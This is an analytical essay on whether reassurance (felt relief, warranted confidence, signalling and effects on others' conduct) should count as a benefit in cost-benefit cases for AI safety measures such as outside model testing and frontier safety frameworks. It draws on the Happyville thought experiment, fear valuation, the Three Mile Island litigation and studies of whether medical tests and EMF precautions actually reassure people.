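# Should reassurance count as a benefit when justifying AI safety measures?

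## The question, and four things reassurance can mean

AI safety measures are steps that companies and governments take to make harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. They include testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft, blocking certain uses and setting rules about when to halt development. People who argue for such measures usually point to the harm they prevent. Many also argue that a measure will provide reassurance, which in the widest sense means making the public, a regulator or a rival company more confident that somebody is handling the risk. It is hard to settle whether reassurance should count as a benefit when weighing a measure against its drawbacks, partly because the word covers several different things.

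An AI company might pay an outside body to test a new model, giving the testers access some weeks before release. The testers try to make the model do things that the company hopes it cannot or will not do, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. They also check whether the company's safeguards still work when someone tries hard to get round them. They report their findings, and the company decides whether to release the model, change it or hold it back. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a state law on the most capable models, will require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess both the potential for catastrophe and whether the safeguards work.

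Advocates can claim at least five benefits for a test like this. It may stop a dangerous release, because outsiders catch a fault that the company's own staff missed. It may calm a worried public. It may inform regulators. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's AI law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. It may serve as proof of good faith, since a company with something to hide would be unlikely to invite inspection. Finally, it may lead rivals to do the same. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that when one company takes on outside auditors, its competitors find it harder to argue that doing so is impractical or premature.

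Stopping a dangerous release is *risk reduction*, meaning that the measure itself makes harm less likely or less severe. The remaining benefits depend at least partly on what other people come to believe.

### The four meanings

*Felt relief* is a reduction in people's fear or anxiety, whether or not the danger has changed. For example, a parent might read that independent experts examined a chatbot and then worry less about their child using it. This is felt relief even if the experts spent only one afternoon on the examination.

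*Warranted confidence* is confidence that matches the evidence about how safe something is. A regulator has it when they read a detailed report of what testers tried and how the model responded, and conclude that the model is probably safe. If the testers find a serious fault, however, the regulator is better informed but less reassured.

A *signal* is an observable act from which others can infer intentions or qualities they cannot see. It is credible when an insincere actor would lose more by sending it than a sincere one would. A company that suspects its model is dangerous has more to lose from an honest outside test than a company with a sound model, so agreeing to the test is some evidence of what the company believes. The inference fails if the company can choose a lenient tester or withhold a bad report, because a careless company then risks no more than a careful one.

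The *effect on others' conduct* is what users, regulators or rivals do differently because they feel reassured. For example, the European Union has a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission promises signatories "increased trust" in its *General FAQ* on the code. In practice, the Commission will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code, while companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Reassurance here changes how officials spend their time. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on whether the signatories are the less risky companies.

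Rivals are a harder case. A competitor might copy the outside test because it now believes the first company will not cut corners, or because it has learned that the test is cheap. Arguments for safety measures often conflate these reasons, but only the first involves reassurance, since only it depends on someone's confidence that a risk is under control.

These meanings come apart easily. The table below takes four invented versions of the outside test and gives a rough judgement of each.

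| Version of the test | Risk reduction | Felt relief | Warranted confidence | Signal | Effect on others' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and secret; testers find a fault and the company fixes it | High | None | None outside the company | None | None |
| Thorough, with a full public report; testers find nothing wrong | None for this model | Some | High | Strong, if the company could not have hidden a bad result | Possible |
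| One day of easy questions, followed by a press release | None | High | None | Weak, since any company could afford it | Possible, perhaps for the worse |
| A costly two-month delay for a test too crude to find faults | Little or none | Some | None | Strong | Possible |

The entry for the thorough public test needs a qualification. A clean report leaves the model as dangerous as before. But the company had to decide on the test without knowing the result, and the test had a real chance of catching something, so an analyst would credit it with that chance. The day of easy questions would earn little credit this way, because it could hardly have caught anything. It might even do harm if it led users to trust the model with more sensitive tasks or a regulator to cancel its own inspection.

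### Cost-benefit cases, safety cases and frameworks

A *cost-benefit case* is an argument for a measure that sets its costs against its benefits, in money where possible. For a safety measure, the simplest version is:

net benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × L − C

Here p₀ is the probability of an accident without the measure, p₁ the probability with it, L the loss if the accident happens, and C the cost of the measure. Suppose an outside test costs $5 million, counting the delay to the release, and lowers the chance of a billion-dollar accident from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. (The RAISE Act includes more than a billion dollars of damage from one incident among its criteria for catastrophe; the other figures are made up.) The expected loss falls by $4 million, so the test's cost exceeds its benefit by $1 million. If reassurance is added as a benefit R worth $2 million, the benefits exceed the cost by $1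 million, though the model is no safer than in the first calculation.

Much therefore depends on whether an analyst includes R, which of the four meanings they give it, and whether the sum already counts some of it elsewhere. For instance, if a rival copies the test and avoids an accident, the analyst could record the gain as a smaller expected loss at the rival company. Recording it again under R would count it twice.

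Many benefits of safety have no market price. Economists usually value them by *willingness to pay*, the most that a person would give up for a change. If each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to lower their own risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $5 million for a change that prevents, on average, one death. Researchers estimate these amounts from surveys or from behavior, such as how much extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. Critics have long objected that richer people can offer more. Economists who use the method also mostly count people's preferences without judging the reasons for them. If one passenger would pay $50 for a safer train and another would pay $50 to stop worrying about trains, the two amounts count equally in the total, though economists and regulators disagree about whether they should.

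A *safety case*, by contrast, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in other hazardous industries wrote safety cases long before AI companies did. Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments that an advanced AI system is safe: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. An outside test can supply evidence for any of them. A safety case may succeed even if the safeguards cost far more than they are worth. Cost-benefit analysis may also favour a cheap improvement that leaves a system well short of safe.

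A *frontier safety framework* is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.) Stelling and colleagues, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and banking, argue that a framework should cover four tasks: identifying risks, analysing them against a stated limit, treating them, and assigning responsibility for decisions. The framework should centre on if-then rules. If a measure of danger reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if the company cannot achieve that, it should pause.

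Actual frameworks follow this pattern unevenly. The evaluation group METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included deployment safeguards and some provision for oversight. Nine set out capability thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine frameworks stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The wording also varies, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" to steps as serious as a pause.

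### From promises to laws

Frameworks began as *voluntary commitments*, public promises that no law required companies to make. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to put their systems through internal and external security testing before release. METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety framework the same year, and the first one appeared that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one.

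Legislators then built on the companies' work. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get powers to check. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law does not require the outside test described above. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no California law requires developers to undergo an audit or sets a standard that a model must meet before release. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up, by November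 16, recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

New York's RAISE Act is designed much like SB 53, and its preamble credits developers with having already made frameworks an industry practice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. The state opened a registration portal for developers on November 10. A week later, the attorney general announced an enforcement team, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines will run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration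 Portal* (2026).

The European Union instead places legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models through its AI Act. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. For the most advanced models, following the code includes supplying a framework to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the legal duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information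 on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Why it matters what counts

Safety measures compete for money, staff and political attention. Money that a company spends on an outside test can't also go toward protecting the model against theft, and the engineers who spend a month helping the testers are often the people who would otherwise be building safeguards. Political attention is even scarcer. Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of only fifteen full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California, whose rules other states have already copied. If those people spend a year on a measure that mainly reassures the public, they have to delay work on another bill.

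Leaving reassurance out of the calculation could also be a mistake. A test that prevents few accidents at one company might still lead three rivals to adopt it, or give a regulator the evidence to act. An analyst who counted only the accidents prevented at that company would reject the test.

The opposite danger is that people accept a hollow measure instead of a real one because it makes them feel that somebody is dealing with the problem. Even a serious law can leave people more confident than its coverage justifies. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. A year later he signed the narrower SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a series of hacks in 2026 in which AI systems were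 implicated, including one involving OpenAI. SB 53 did not displace the broader bill, which had already been vetoed. But any Californian who took its passage to mean that the state had such incidents under control was mistaken.

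## Is relief from fear a benefit when the danger is small?

Relief from fear is the hardest kind of reassurance to account for in a cost-benefit case, because a measure can provide it without making anyone safer. In *Trouble in Happyville* (1992), the economist Portney described an imaginary town where relief is almost certainly all a measure could provide.

Happyville has 1,000 adult residents. Their drinking water contains a naturally occurring substance that they all believe may explain the town's above-average cancer rate. They insist on a very expensive treatment system, and each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year for it. The town's Director of Environmental Protection has asked the world's ten best risk assessors to examine the substance. All ten, including several who work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher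 doses than the residents receive. They can't prove it is harmless, but each would stake their professional reputation on it. The Director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all government officials and remain unconvinced and frightened.

Portney asked readers whether the annual benefits of removing the substance were $1,000,000, zero, or something in between. The answer could be $1,000,000 because the residents were willing to pay that much, or zero because the treatment would probably not prevent a single case of cancer.

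He then changed the story so that a factory had put the substance in the water, a state-of-the-art survey had produced the $1,000 figure, and someone had sued the polluter. Would a reader who answered $1,000,000 to the first question support awarding $1,000,000 a year in damages, when the best assessors in the world still found no evidence of harm?

Someone could answer yes to the first question and no to the second. In the first case the residents spend their own money on what may be their own mistake, while in the second a court takes the money from somebody else. People answering a survey may also name a larger sum if they expect a company to pay it. But the residents are equally frightened in both cases, so anyone who gives different answers has to explain the difference by who ought to pay, not by whether the fear matters.

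### The argument for counting fear

The argument for counting relief from fear as a benefit is that fear reduces people's welfare, and cost-benefit analysis counts losses of welfare. Removing fear is therefore a benefit, even if the measure removes no danger.

Few people would reject the first premise. Someone who lies awake worrying about tap water is worse off than someone who sleeps, even if the worry is groundless. Fear can be useful when it makes people careful about a real danger, but in Happyville there is almost certainly nothing to be careful about.

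The second premise depends on what cost-benefit analysis is for. If the purpose is to satisfy people's preferences, the analyst should count the whole $1,000. An analyst whose purpose is to make people's lives go better can count the residents' distress but not their wish to remove a harmless substance. *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, a paper in welfare economics, takes the second view. It assumes that policy should aim at people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, and accepts that this is sometimes somewhat paternalistic. People's beliefs about risk still matter on this view, partly because of the mental suffering that comes with them. The answer to Portney's first question would then lie between zero and $1,000,000.

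The legal scholar Matthew Adler gave the fullest defence of this position in *Fear Assessment* (2004). Adler pointed out that American agencies put prices on deaths and injuries, and even on minor complaints such as headaches and coughs, but almost never on fear. He proposed that they treat fear as they treat a headache. An agency would predict how many days of fear a measure would prevent, then multiply that number by a standard price for a "fear-day". Researchers would find the price by asking people in surveys what they would pay to avoid one. The calculation is:

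value of relief = N × d × v

Here N is the number of people affected, d the number of fear-days that each of them avoids in a year, and v the price of a fear-day. If Happyville's 1,000 residents each worry about the water on 50 days a year, and avoiding a day of worry is worth $2, then ending the worry is worth $100,000 a year. (Both the 50 days and the $2 are made up.)

An advantage of this method is that the residents' mistake about the water doesn't affect the price, because people can say what they would pay to avoid a day of anxiety without having any opinion about the water. The method is cruder in other ways. A day with one passing thought about cancer is very different from a day of panic, so unless the survey distinguished several grades of fear, its price would be wrong for many people. The number of fear-days would also depend largely on what people report about themselves, and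 they might report more if they knew that their answers would affect the decision.

### Payments that rest on a mistake

The most common objection to the $1,000,000 answer is that the residents are paying for fewer cancers, which they won't get. If a collector offers $1,000 for a copy of a painting because he thinks it is the original, his offer doesn't show that the copy is worth $1,000, even to him.

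Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) apply a test of this kind in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*. They hold that willingness to pay should set the value of a measure only if the public would pay the same with full knowledge of the risks. They ran three surveys about drinking water to see how far the amounts people say they would pay depart from this standard. In the largest, they told respondents that tests had found small amounts of painkillers, hormones and antibiotics in water used by over 40 million Americans, and that scientists did not know whether these could cause serious health risks. Each respondent saw one annual price, between $50 and $250, and said whether they would pay it to eliminate the risk. The researchers estimated average willingness to pay from the share who accepted each price.

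The other two surveys asked about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastic water bottles, and the weed killer atrazine. In both, the researchers also compared people who thought the chemical put them at risk with people who were unsure or thought it did not.

| Hazard | Respondents | Average willingness to pay per year | Thought they were at risk | Not sure | Thought they were not at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
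| Prescription drugs | 4,462 | $157 | | | |
| BPA | 2,797 | $159 | $205 | $174 | $60 |
| Atrazine | 812 | $147 | $229 | $168 | $83 |

To judge whether these sums were reasonable, Viscusi and colleagues valued each death prevented at $10 million. At that rate, $157 is a reasonable price for avoiding a yearly risk of death of about 1.6 in 100,000. A risk of that size would kill about 5,100 Americans a year, roughly as many as die from injuries at work. Nothing suggests that drugs in tap water kill that many. The doses are typically less than a thousandth of the smallest dose that has a medical effect, and the World Health Organization did not recommend action.

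The comparison somewhat overstates the error because it treats a household's payment as protecting only one person. Households average about two and a half people, so the implied toll is nearer 2,000 deaths a year, which is still far more than the evidence supports.

Unlike the residents of Happyville, however, these respondents had not been told that ten experts had cleared the water. The BPA question said that governments might declare some bottles toxic, and the atrazine question mentioned birth defects in laboratory animals, but neither gave a probability. Someone who believed these descriptions and offered $150 may have been cautious rather than irrational. The surveys also did not separate payment for safety from payment for relief. People who thought that atrazine posed no risk to them would still pay $83 a year on average, perhaps for other people's safety, perhaps because they were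 not quite sure, or perhaps to stop having to think about it.

The objection can also go too far, because people sometimes disagree with experts without having made a mistake. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes how, in the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with those of its own experts. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, neither of which the experts ranked at all. The experts rated indoor radon a high risk, but the public put it near the bottom. Sunstein contrasts "technocrats", who want government to follow the evidence, with "populists", who want it to follow what citizens actually fear. He sides mostly with the technocrats because he thinks people make large and predictable errors about risk. But he also thinks that some deaths are worse than others, and that government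 should "respond to people's values, not to their errors".

Linnerooth-Buyer's *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (1993) compares two risks. In the first, 1,000 people each run an independent one-in-1,000 risk of death. In the second, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that all of them die together. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths, which is one. Someone who would pay more to remove the second risk may understand the numbers and still think it worse for a whole community to die at once. Linnerooth-Buyer argues that cost-benefit analysis can't ignore this preference if it is based on people's own judgement of their welfare. Such an analysis will favour saving the most lives only if people care only about their odds of survival.

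Happyville's residents have no such value at stake. They want the treatment because they think the substance causes cancer, and would presumably stop wanting it if they believed the assessors. That is a good reason to reject the $1,000,000 answer, but not enough to justify answering zero. If the residents were fully informed, they would neither want the treatment nor fear the substance, so relief would have no value under the test that Viscusi and colleagues propose. But they are not fully informed and are losing sleep, and their distress is as real as any other even though it comes from a false belief.

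### Splitting the thousand dollars

Suppose $900 of each resident's $1,000 is for the cancers they believe the treatment would prevent, and $100 is for relief from fear. The real split would be hard to measure. A researcher might ask what residents would pay for something that ended their worry without changing the water, but people who believe their water is poisonous may not want to stop worrying about it.

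An analyst could then put the benefit of removing the substance at $1,000,000 (everything the residents would pay), $100,000 (relief alone) or zero. Suppose a treatment plant costs $600,000 a year, while a laboratory the residents trust could test the water for $20,000 a year, and its reports would relieve half of their fear. That relief is worth $50 per resident, or $50,000 in total. The value of the test excludes the $900 because the test removes nothing from the water.

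| What the analyst counts | Benefit of the plant | Net benefit of the plant | Benefit of the test | Net benefit of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the residents would pay | $1,000,000 | +$400,000 | $50,000 | +$30,000 |
| Relief only | $100,000 | −$500,000 | $50,000 | +$30,000 |
| Neither | $0 | −$600,000 | $0 | −$20,000 |

An analyst who counts the residents' whole $1,000 would build the plant. One who counts only their felt relief would reject the plant but pay for the test, and one who counts neither would do nothing. Counting relief can therefore justify spending some money on a harmless substance, but usually much less than frightened people would offer.

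The test could also change the plant's result in the first row. If the test relieves fear by persuading people that the water is safe, it should also lower what they would pay for the plant. If it cut their offers from $1,000 to $500, the plant would bring $500,000 of benefits at a cost of $600,000, and would fail even by the most generous count. It would be odd for a town to spend $600,000 a year because of a preference that a $20,000 test could change.

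With different numbers, relief alone could justify the cost of the plant. At $2 for each fear-day, the plant breaks even if it spares every resident 300 days of worry a year. If residents worried every day, ending the worry would be worth $730,000, or $130,000 more than the plant costs. The test would still be better value, because it would provide half of that relief, worth $365,000, for $20,000. Once the town had paid for the test, the plant could add only the other half, for another $600,000.

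An analyst could easily count fear twice with these figures. The $1,000 already includes $100 for relief, so adding a separate price for fear to the residents' full willingness to pay would give $1,100 each. The same could happen with real measures. The extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs may partly compensate them for being afraid at work, so an analyst who values safety by that pay and then adds an amount for fear could count part of the fear twice. The mistake is easier to avoid in Happyville because, according to the evidence, the physical risk reduction is worth practically nothing, which leaves only relief to value.

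### Cheaper cures, and the people who spread fear

If fear rests on a mistake, the obvious remedy is to correct it. *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* therefore sets out rules both for spending on reducing the risk and for spending on information that helps people perceive it more accurately. The calculations above suggest that spending on information will often be the better choice when the danger is very small, since information usually costs less than engineering.

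Portney ruled out this option by stipulating that the Director had already tried it, but it sometimes works outside Happyville. The survey on prescription drugs ran in four rounds between May 2008 and October 2009, while the number of national news stories on the subject rose from 109 to 296. The share of respondents willing to pay $50 was the same in the earlier and later rounds, but the share willing to pay $200 was six percentage points lower in the later rounds. Viscusi and colleagues think that growing coverage, with no reports of anyone coming to harm, made the risk seem more ordinary. But the later rounds also came after the financial crisis of autumn 2008, when many households had less money to spare, so the coverage may explain only part of the fall.

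When informing people doesn't work, the case for removing a harmless substance can be stronger than their relief alone would suggest. *Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) returns to Portney's town and compares two well-meaning Directors. A populist Director maximises welfare according to the residents' beliefs, and may clean the water for that reason. A paternalist Director knows the water is safe and maximises welfare according to that belief. Salanié and Treich found that the paternalist may also clean the water, because the Director must consider how citizens respond to regulation.

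For example, suppose that each resident spends $700 a year on bottled water out of fear of the tap water. A $600,000 plant that got them to drink tap water again would save them $700,000, so the town would be $100,000 better off even if the analyst gave no value to relief. The analyst should record that saving as an effect on others' conduct. It may also be one reason the residents offered $1,000, so adding it to that figure would again count the same benefit twice.

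Too little public worry can also justify a change of policy. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, a theoretical paper on regulators who disagree with the public about a risk, found that in many situations the best adjustment depends on how far apart the two sets of beliefs are, not on whether the public overestimates or underestimates the risk.

A further objection is that counting fear as a cost rewards people who spread it. At $2 a fear-day, Happyville's plant fails if the residents worry on 50 days a year and passes if they worry on more than 300. A firm hoping to build the plant would therefore have a reason to pay for frightening leaflets, and it would probably know how to write effective ones. Sunstein explains that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, which is one reason they overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimate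 deaths from asthma and diabetes. He concludes that a vivid example attracts far more public concern than statistical analysis does.

A frightened person suffers just as much if someone frightened them on purpose, so the analyst can't simply ignore the fear that a campaign has caused. But a town that pays to relieve every fear will, over time, give people reason to create more. The analyst could count the extra fear that the policy encourages as one of its harms, though this would be hard to estimate. A simpler safeguard is to prefer remedies that don't benefit the people spreading the fear. For example, the plant's builder gains nothing if the town responds to the leaflets by hiring an independent laboratory.

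Spending on relief also leaves less money for reducing real dangers. Hazardous waste sites are among the public's main environmental concerns, and the US government cleans up the worst of them under its Superfund programme. Viscusi and colleagues report that at a sample of 99 of these sites, the median cost of preventing one case of cancer was $10.9 billion, about a thousand times what economists would consider worth paying. Some of that spending may have bought peace of mind for people living nearby, but their relief would have to be worth an enormous amount to make up the difference. The same money could have prevented many cancers elsewhere.

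Relief can still have value even if paying for it takes money from hospitals, just as shorter journeys have value even though building roads does the same. But relief should be weighed against what else the money could buy, and Happyville's plant would usually be a worse use of the money.

### Fear of an accident at Three Mile Island

An American court case raised a version of the question about an actual danger. On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. No dangerous radiation escaped, but the governor recommended evacuating pregnant women and small children, and many residents left their homes for several days. The other reactor was already shut down for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered its owner to keep it shut until the Commission decided whether it was safe to run.

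A local group, People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), argued that the Commission also had to consider the fear that a restart would cause. It described residents with anxiety, a sense of helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers, and warned that businesses and doctors would avoid the area. The Commission decided not to take evidence on this. In *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), a federal appeals court ruled for PANE. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to report the environmental effects of their major actions, and the court held that those effects include effects on psychological health.

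The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE* (1983). The justices read the Act as concerned with the physical environment, and required a reasonably close causal link between a physical change and the harm. The Commission had considered the low-level radiation and warm water that restarting the reactor would release, as well as the chance of an accident. But the residents' distress would come from the risk of an accident and their perception of that risk. The Court held that the Act did not cover this distress, because a risk is by definition not yet a physical event, and its place in the causal chain made the chain too long.

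This ruling has limited bearing on whether fear is a cost. The justices were interpreting a single statute, and all the parties agreed that human health can include psychological health. Justice Brennan, who joined the opinion, added that psychological injuries can fall under the Act, for instance when people directly see or hear a change in their surroundings. The justices noted that PANE's members saw a much greater risk than the Commission did, but their reasoning would have excluded the members' distress even if they had judged the risk correctly.

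The Court's practical concerns apply more widely. Agencies would have to acquire psychiatric expertise they don't otherwise need, leaving less time for physical harms. They would also struggle to tell people who suffer because of a risk from people who are distressed because they oppose the decision. Anyone counting fear-days would have the same difficulty, since a person who wants a reactor to stay shut has a strong reason to report more of them. The justices thought such opposition belonged in the political process.

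### Where AI differs from Happyville

In Portney's story, all ten assessors agree that the substance is harmless, so the residents are almost certainly wrong to fear it. Experts disagree about the danger of advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the kind of AI that now dominates the field. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the idea. An analyst who treats public fear of AI as an error is taking a side in this dispute.

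Even a little expert disagreement would change the result in Happyville. Suppose nine of the ten assessors still put the risk at zero, but the tenth thinks the substance gives each resident a one-in-1,000 chance of dying each year. If the Director gives all ten equal weight, the average risk is one in 10,000. At $10 million for each death prevented, removing that risk is worth $1,000 a year to each resident, the same amount they offered to pay. The $600,000 plant would then pass a cost-benefit test on risk reduction alone.

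Equal weights may be the wrong choice, because the tenth assessor might be less competent than the others or might have noticed something they missed. Disagreement among experts also doesn't make every fear reasonable. Viscusi and colleagues warn that when experts conflict, people's beliefs tend to move towards the worst case. Residents who listened only to the tenth assessor would value the treatment at $10,000 a year each, ten times what the averaged evidence supports. But the analyst can no longer correct them just by telling them the experts have found no danger.

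The kind of harm also matters, because an AI catastrophe might kill many people at once, as in the second of Linnerooth-Buyer's two cases. Some members of the public may therefore want to spend more on AI safety than the expected number of deaths would justify. They might hold this preference however well informed they were, so an analyst who attributed it to ignorance would be overriding one of their values.

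Some fears about AI may still resemble Happyville's. Parents might worry that a school's reading software is recording their children, even though an inspection has shown that it has no access to a microphone. Relief from that worry is a benefit, and publishing the inspection report is probably the cheapest way to provide it.

For the larger dangers, relief without safety can do harm. Suppose Happyville's residents have been drinking bottled water to protect themselves, and the town installs a filter that removes nothing. They feel better and go back to the tap. If all ten assessors are right, the filter provides relief worth $100,000 a year and hurts nobody. If the tenth assessor is right, one resident can be expected to die each year as a result. Even if the tenth assessor has only a 10% chance of being right, the expected loss is worth $1,000,000 a year, ten times the value of the relief.

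## Do safety measures in fact reassure people?

The Happyville calculations were based on the assumption that a trusted laboratory's reports would relieve half of the residents' fear. If the reports had relieved none of it, the town would have wasted its $20,000. Anyone who counts reassurance as a benefit of a safety measure similarly assumes that the measure will reassure people. Researchers have tested this assumption in several fields, with mixed results. Measures that doctors and officials expect to reassure people often don't.

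### Medical tests that find nothing wrong

Doctors often test patients who are probably fine, partly to reassure them. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) pooled 14 randomised trials of this practice, with 3,828 patients. The patients had symptoms such as indigestion, back pain or headaches that were unlikely to mean serious disease. Each trial gave some patients an early test, such as an X-ray or an endoscopy (a camera passed into the stomach), and gave the rest ordinary care or treatment without one.

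Three of the trials asked patients whether they feared a serious illness. More than three months later, the odds of this fear were 13% lower among those who had the test, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 39% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Two trials measured general anxiety and found no significant difference, though the tested patients were, if anything, slightly more anxious. Ten trials tracked symptoms, and testing had no effect on whether they persisted.

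When Rolfe and Burton excluded two unusual trials, they found that tested patients made somewhat fewer later visits to a doctor. But doctors had to test about 16 patients with indigestion, or 26 with back pain, to avoid one visit. The health policy blog The Incidental Economist quotes an estimate that avoiding one $100 visit costs between $4,000 and $16,000 in tests, assuming 20 tests per visit avoided.

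These trials may understate how much a test can reassure people. In the endoscopy trials, between 10% and 66% of the comparison patients later had an endoscopy anyway, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups. Three trials are also too few to rule out a fairly large effect on worry, and in the headache trial a brain scan did more to reduce worry among very anxious patients. Still, the evidence is against a large, lasting effect on most people.

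Rolfe and Burton think the reassurance is real but brief. They distinguish a short-lived feeling of relief from a lasting change in what patients believe about their symptoms, and cite observational studies in which worry returned within hours of a normal result. The trials took their measurements weeks or months later, when the initial relief would have faded. In one of the back pain trials, patients were willing to pay for the reassurance of a normal X-ray, although X-rays had no detectable effect on their worry. This is a problem for measuring the value of relief by willingness to pay, because people may offer money for relief that they wrongly expect to last.

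A later trial found a clearer benefit. In *Psychological impact of lung cancer screening using a novel antibody blood test*, Hancox, Ayling and colleagues (2022) followed 1,032 Scottish smokers and former smokers aged 50 to 75 within a larger randomised trial. Some had a blood test for signs of lung cancer and others did not. People who tested negative received a letter saying that 98 or 99 out of 100 people with that result do not have lung cancer. Three months later, their odds of worrying about the disease were about half those of people who had no test, after adjusting for how worried people were at the start. They also reported better moods for six months, but the difference was no longer significant by twelve months.

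The change was smaller than "half the odds" suggests. Among people who tested negative, 58% reported some worry about lung cancer before the trial, and 56% still did three months after the result. Positive results also alarmed some people. A month after a positive result, people's odds of worrying about tests were more than three times those of people who had not been tested, although eight out of nine people who test positive do not have lung cancer. A test that can find a fault will sometimes frighten people, so an analyst who counts the relief from good results should subtract the worry from bad ones. Waiting can be unpleasant too. In one study described in the review *Patient-reported outcomes associated with cancer screening*, the share of women reporting worry rose from 11% to 18% while they waited for a mammogram and its results.

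Explanation seems to work better than testing alone. Traeger and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Primary Care-Based Education on Reassurance in Patients*, combined 14 trials with 4,872 patients who had recently developed back pain. Patients who received structured education were less worried than those who had usual care, both soon afterwards and in the long term. The effect was small. In the long term, the average patient in the education group was less worried than about 56% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if education had no effect. But educating only 17 patients prevented one visit on average, without any scan. Patients also found doctors significantly more reassuring than nurses or physiotherapists.

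### Precautions that cause alarm

A patient who has a test usually suspects a problem already. But news of many safety measures also reaches people who have hardly thought about the danger, and it may be their first hint that the danger exists.

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions reassure people about "electrosmog", a popular name for the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts. In October 2003 they gave short texts to 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck. Every text mentioned a debate about the risks and reported that, according to an international radiation commission, existing limits protected the public adequately. Three-quarters of the participants also read about one of three precautions. In one version, the commission recommended keeping exposure as low as possible. In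 another, local communities demanded that masts be kept away from schools and hospitals. In the third, Switzerland made its limits ten times stricter.

Participants then rated how threatened they felt on a seven-point scale. Those who had read about any of the three precautions felt more threatened than those who had not, although the difference for the first precaution fell just short of statistical significance. Half of the texts also mentioned that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, but this had no measurable effect on the ratings. Readers seem to have taken action by the authorities as a stronger sign of danger than a statement that some scientists had doubts.

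A second experiment, with 84 participants, tested a different precaution. Some participants read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. They did not feel significantly more threatened, but they had less trust that public health was protected. Wiedemann and Schütz concede that the effects in both experiments were small, but point out that policymakers adopt such precautions hoping to calm people, and the effects were in the opposite direction.

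Other researchers found much the same on average. In *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2020) reviewed 27 studies, most of them experiments. In their pooled results on precautions, the average person who had read about a precaution rated the risk from phones or masts higher than about 56% of those who had not. Not everyone agrees that precautions are to blame. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* mentions a study in which brochures about electromagnetic fields raised people's sense of risk whether or not they mentioned precautions, so bringing up the subject may have been enough.

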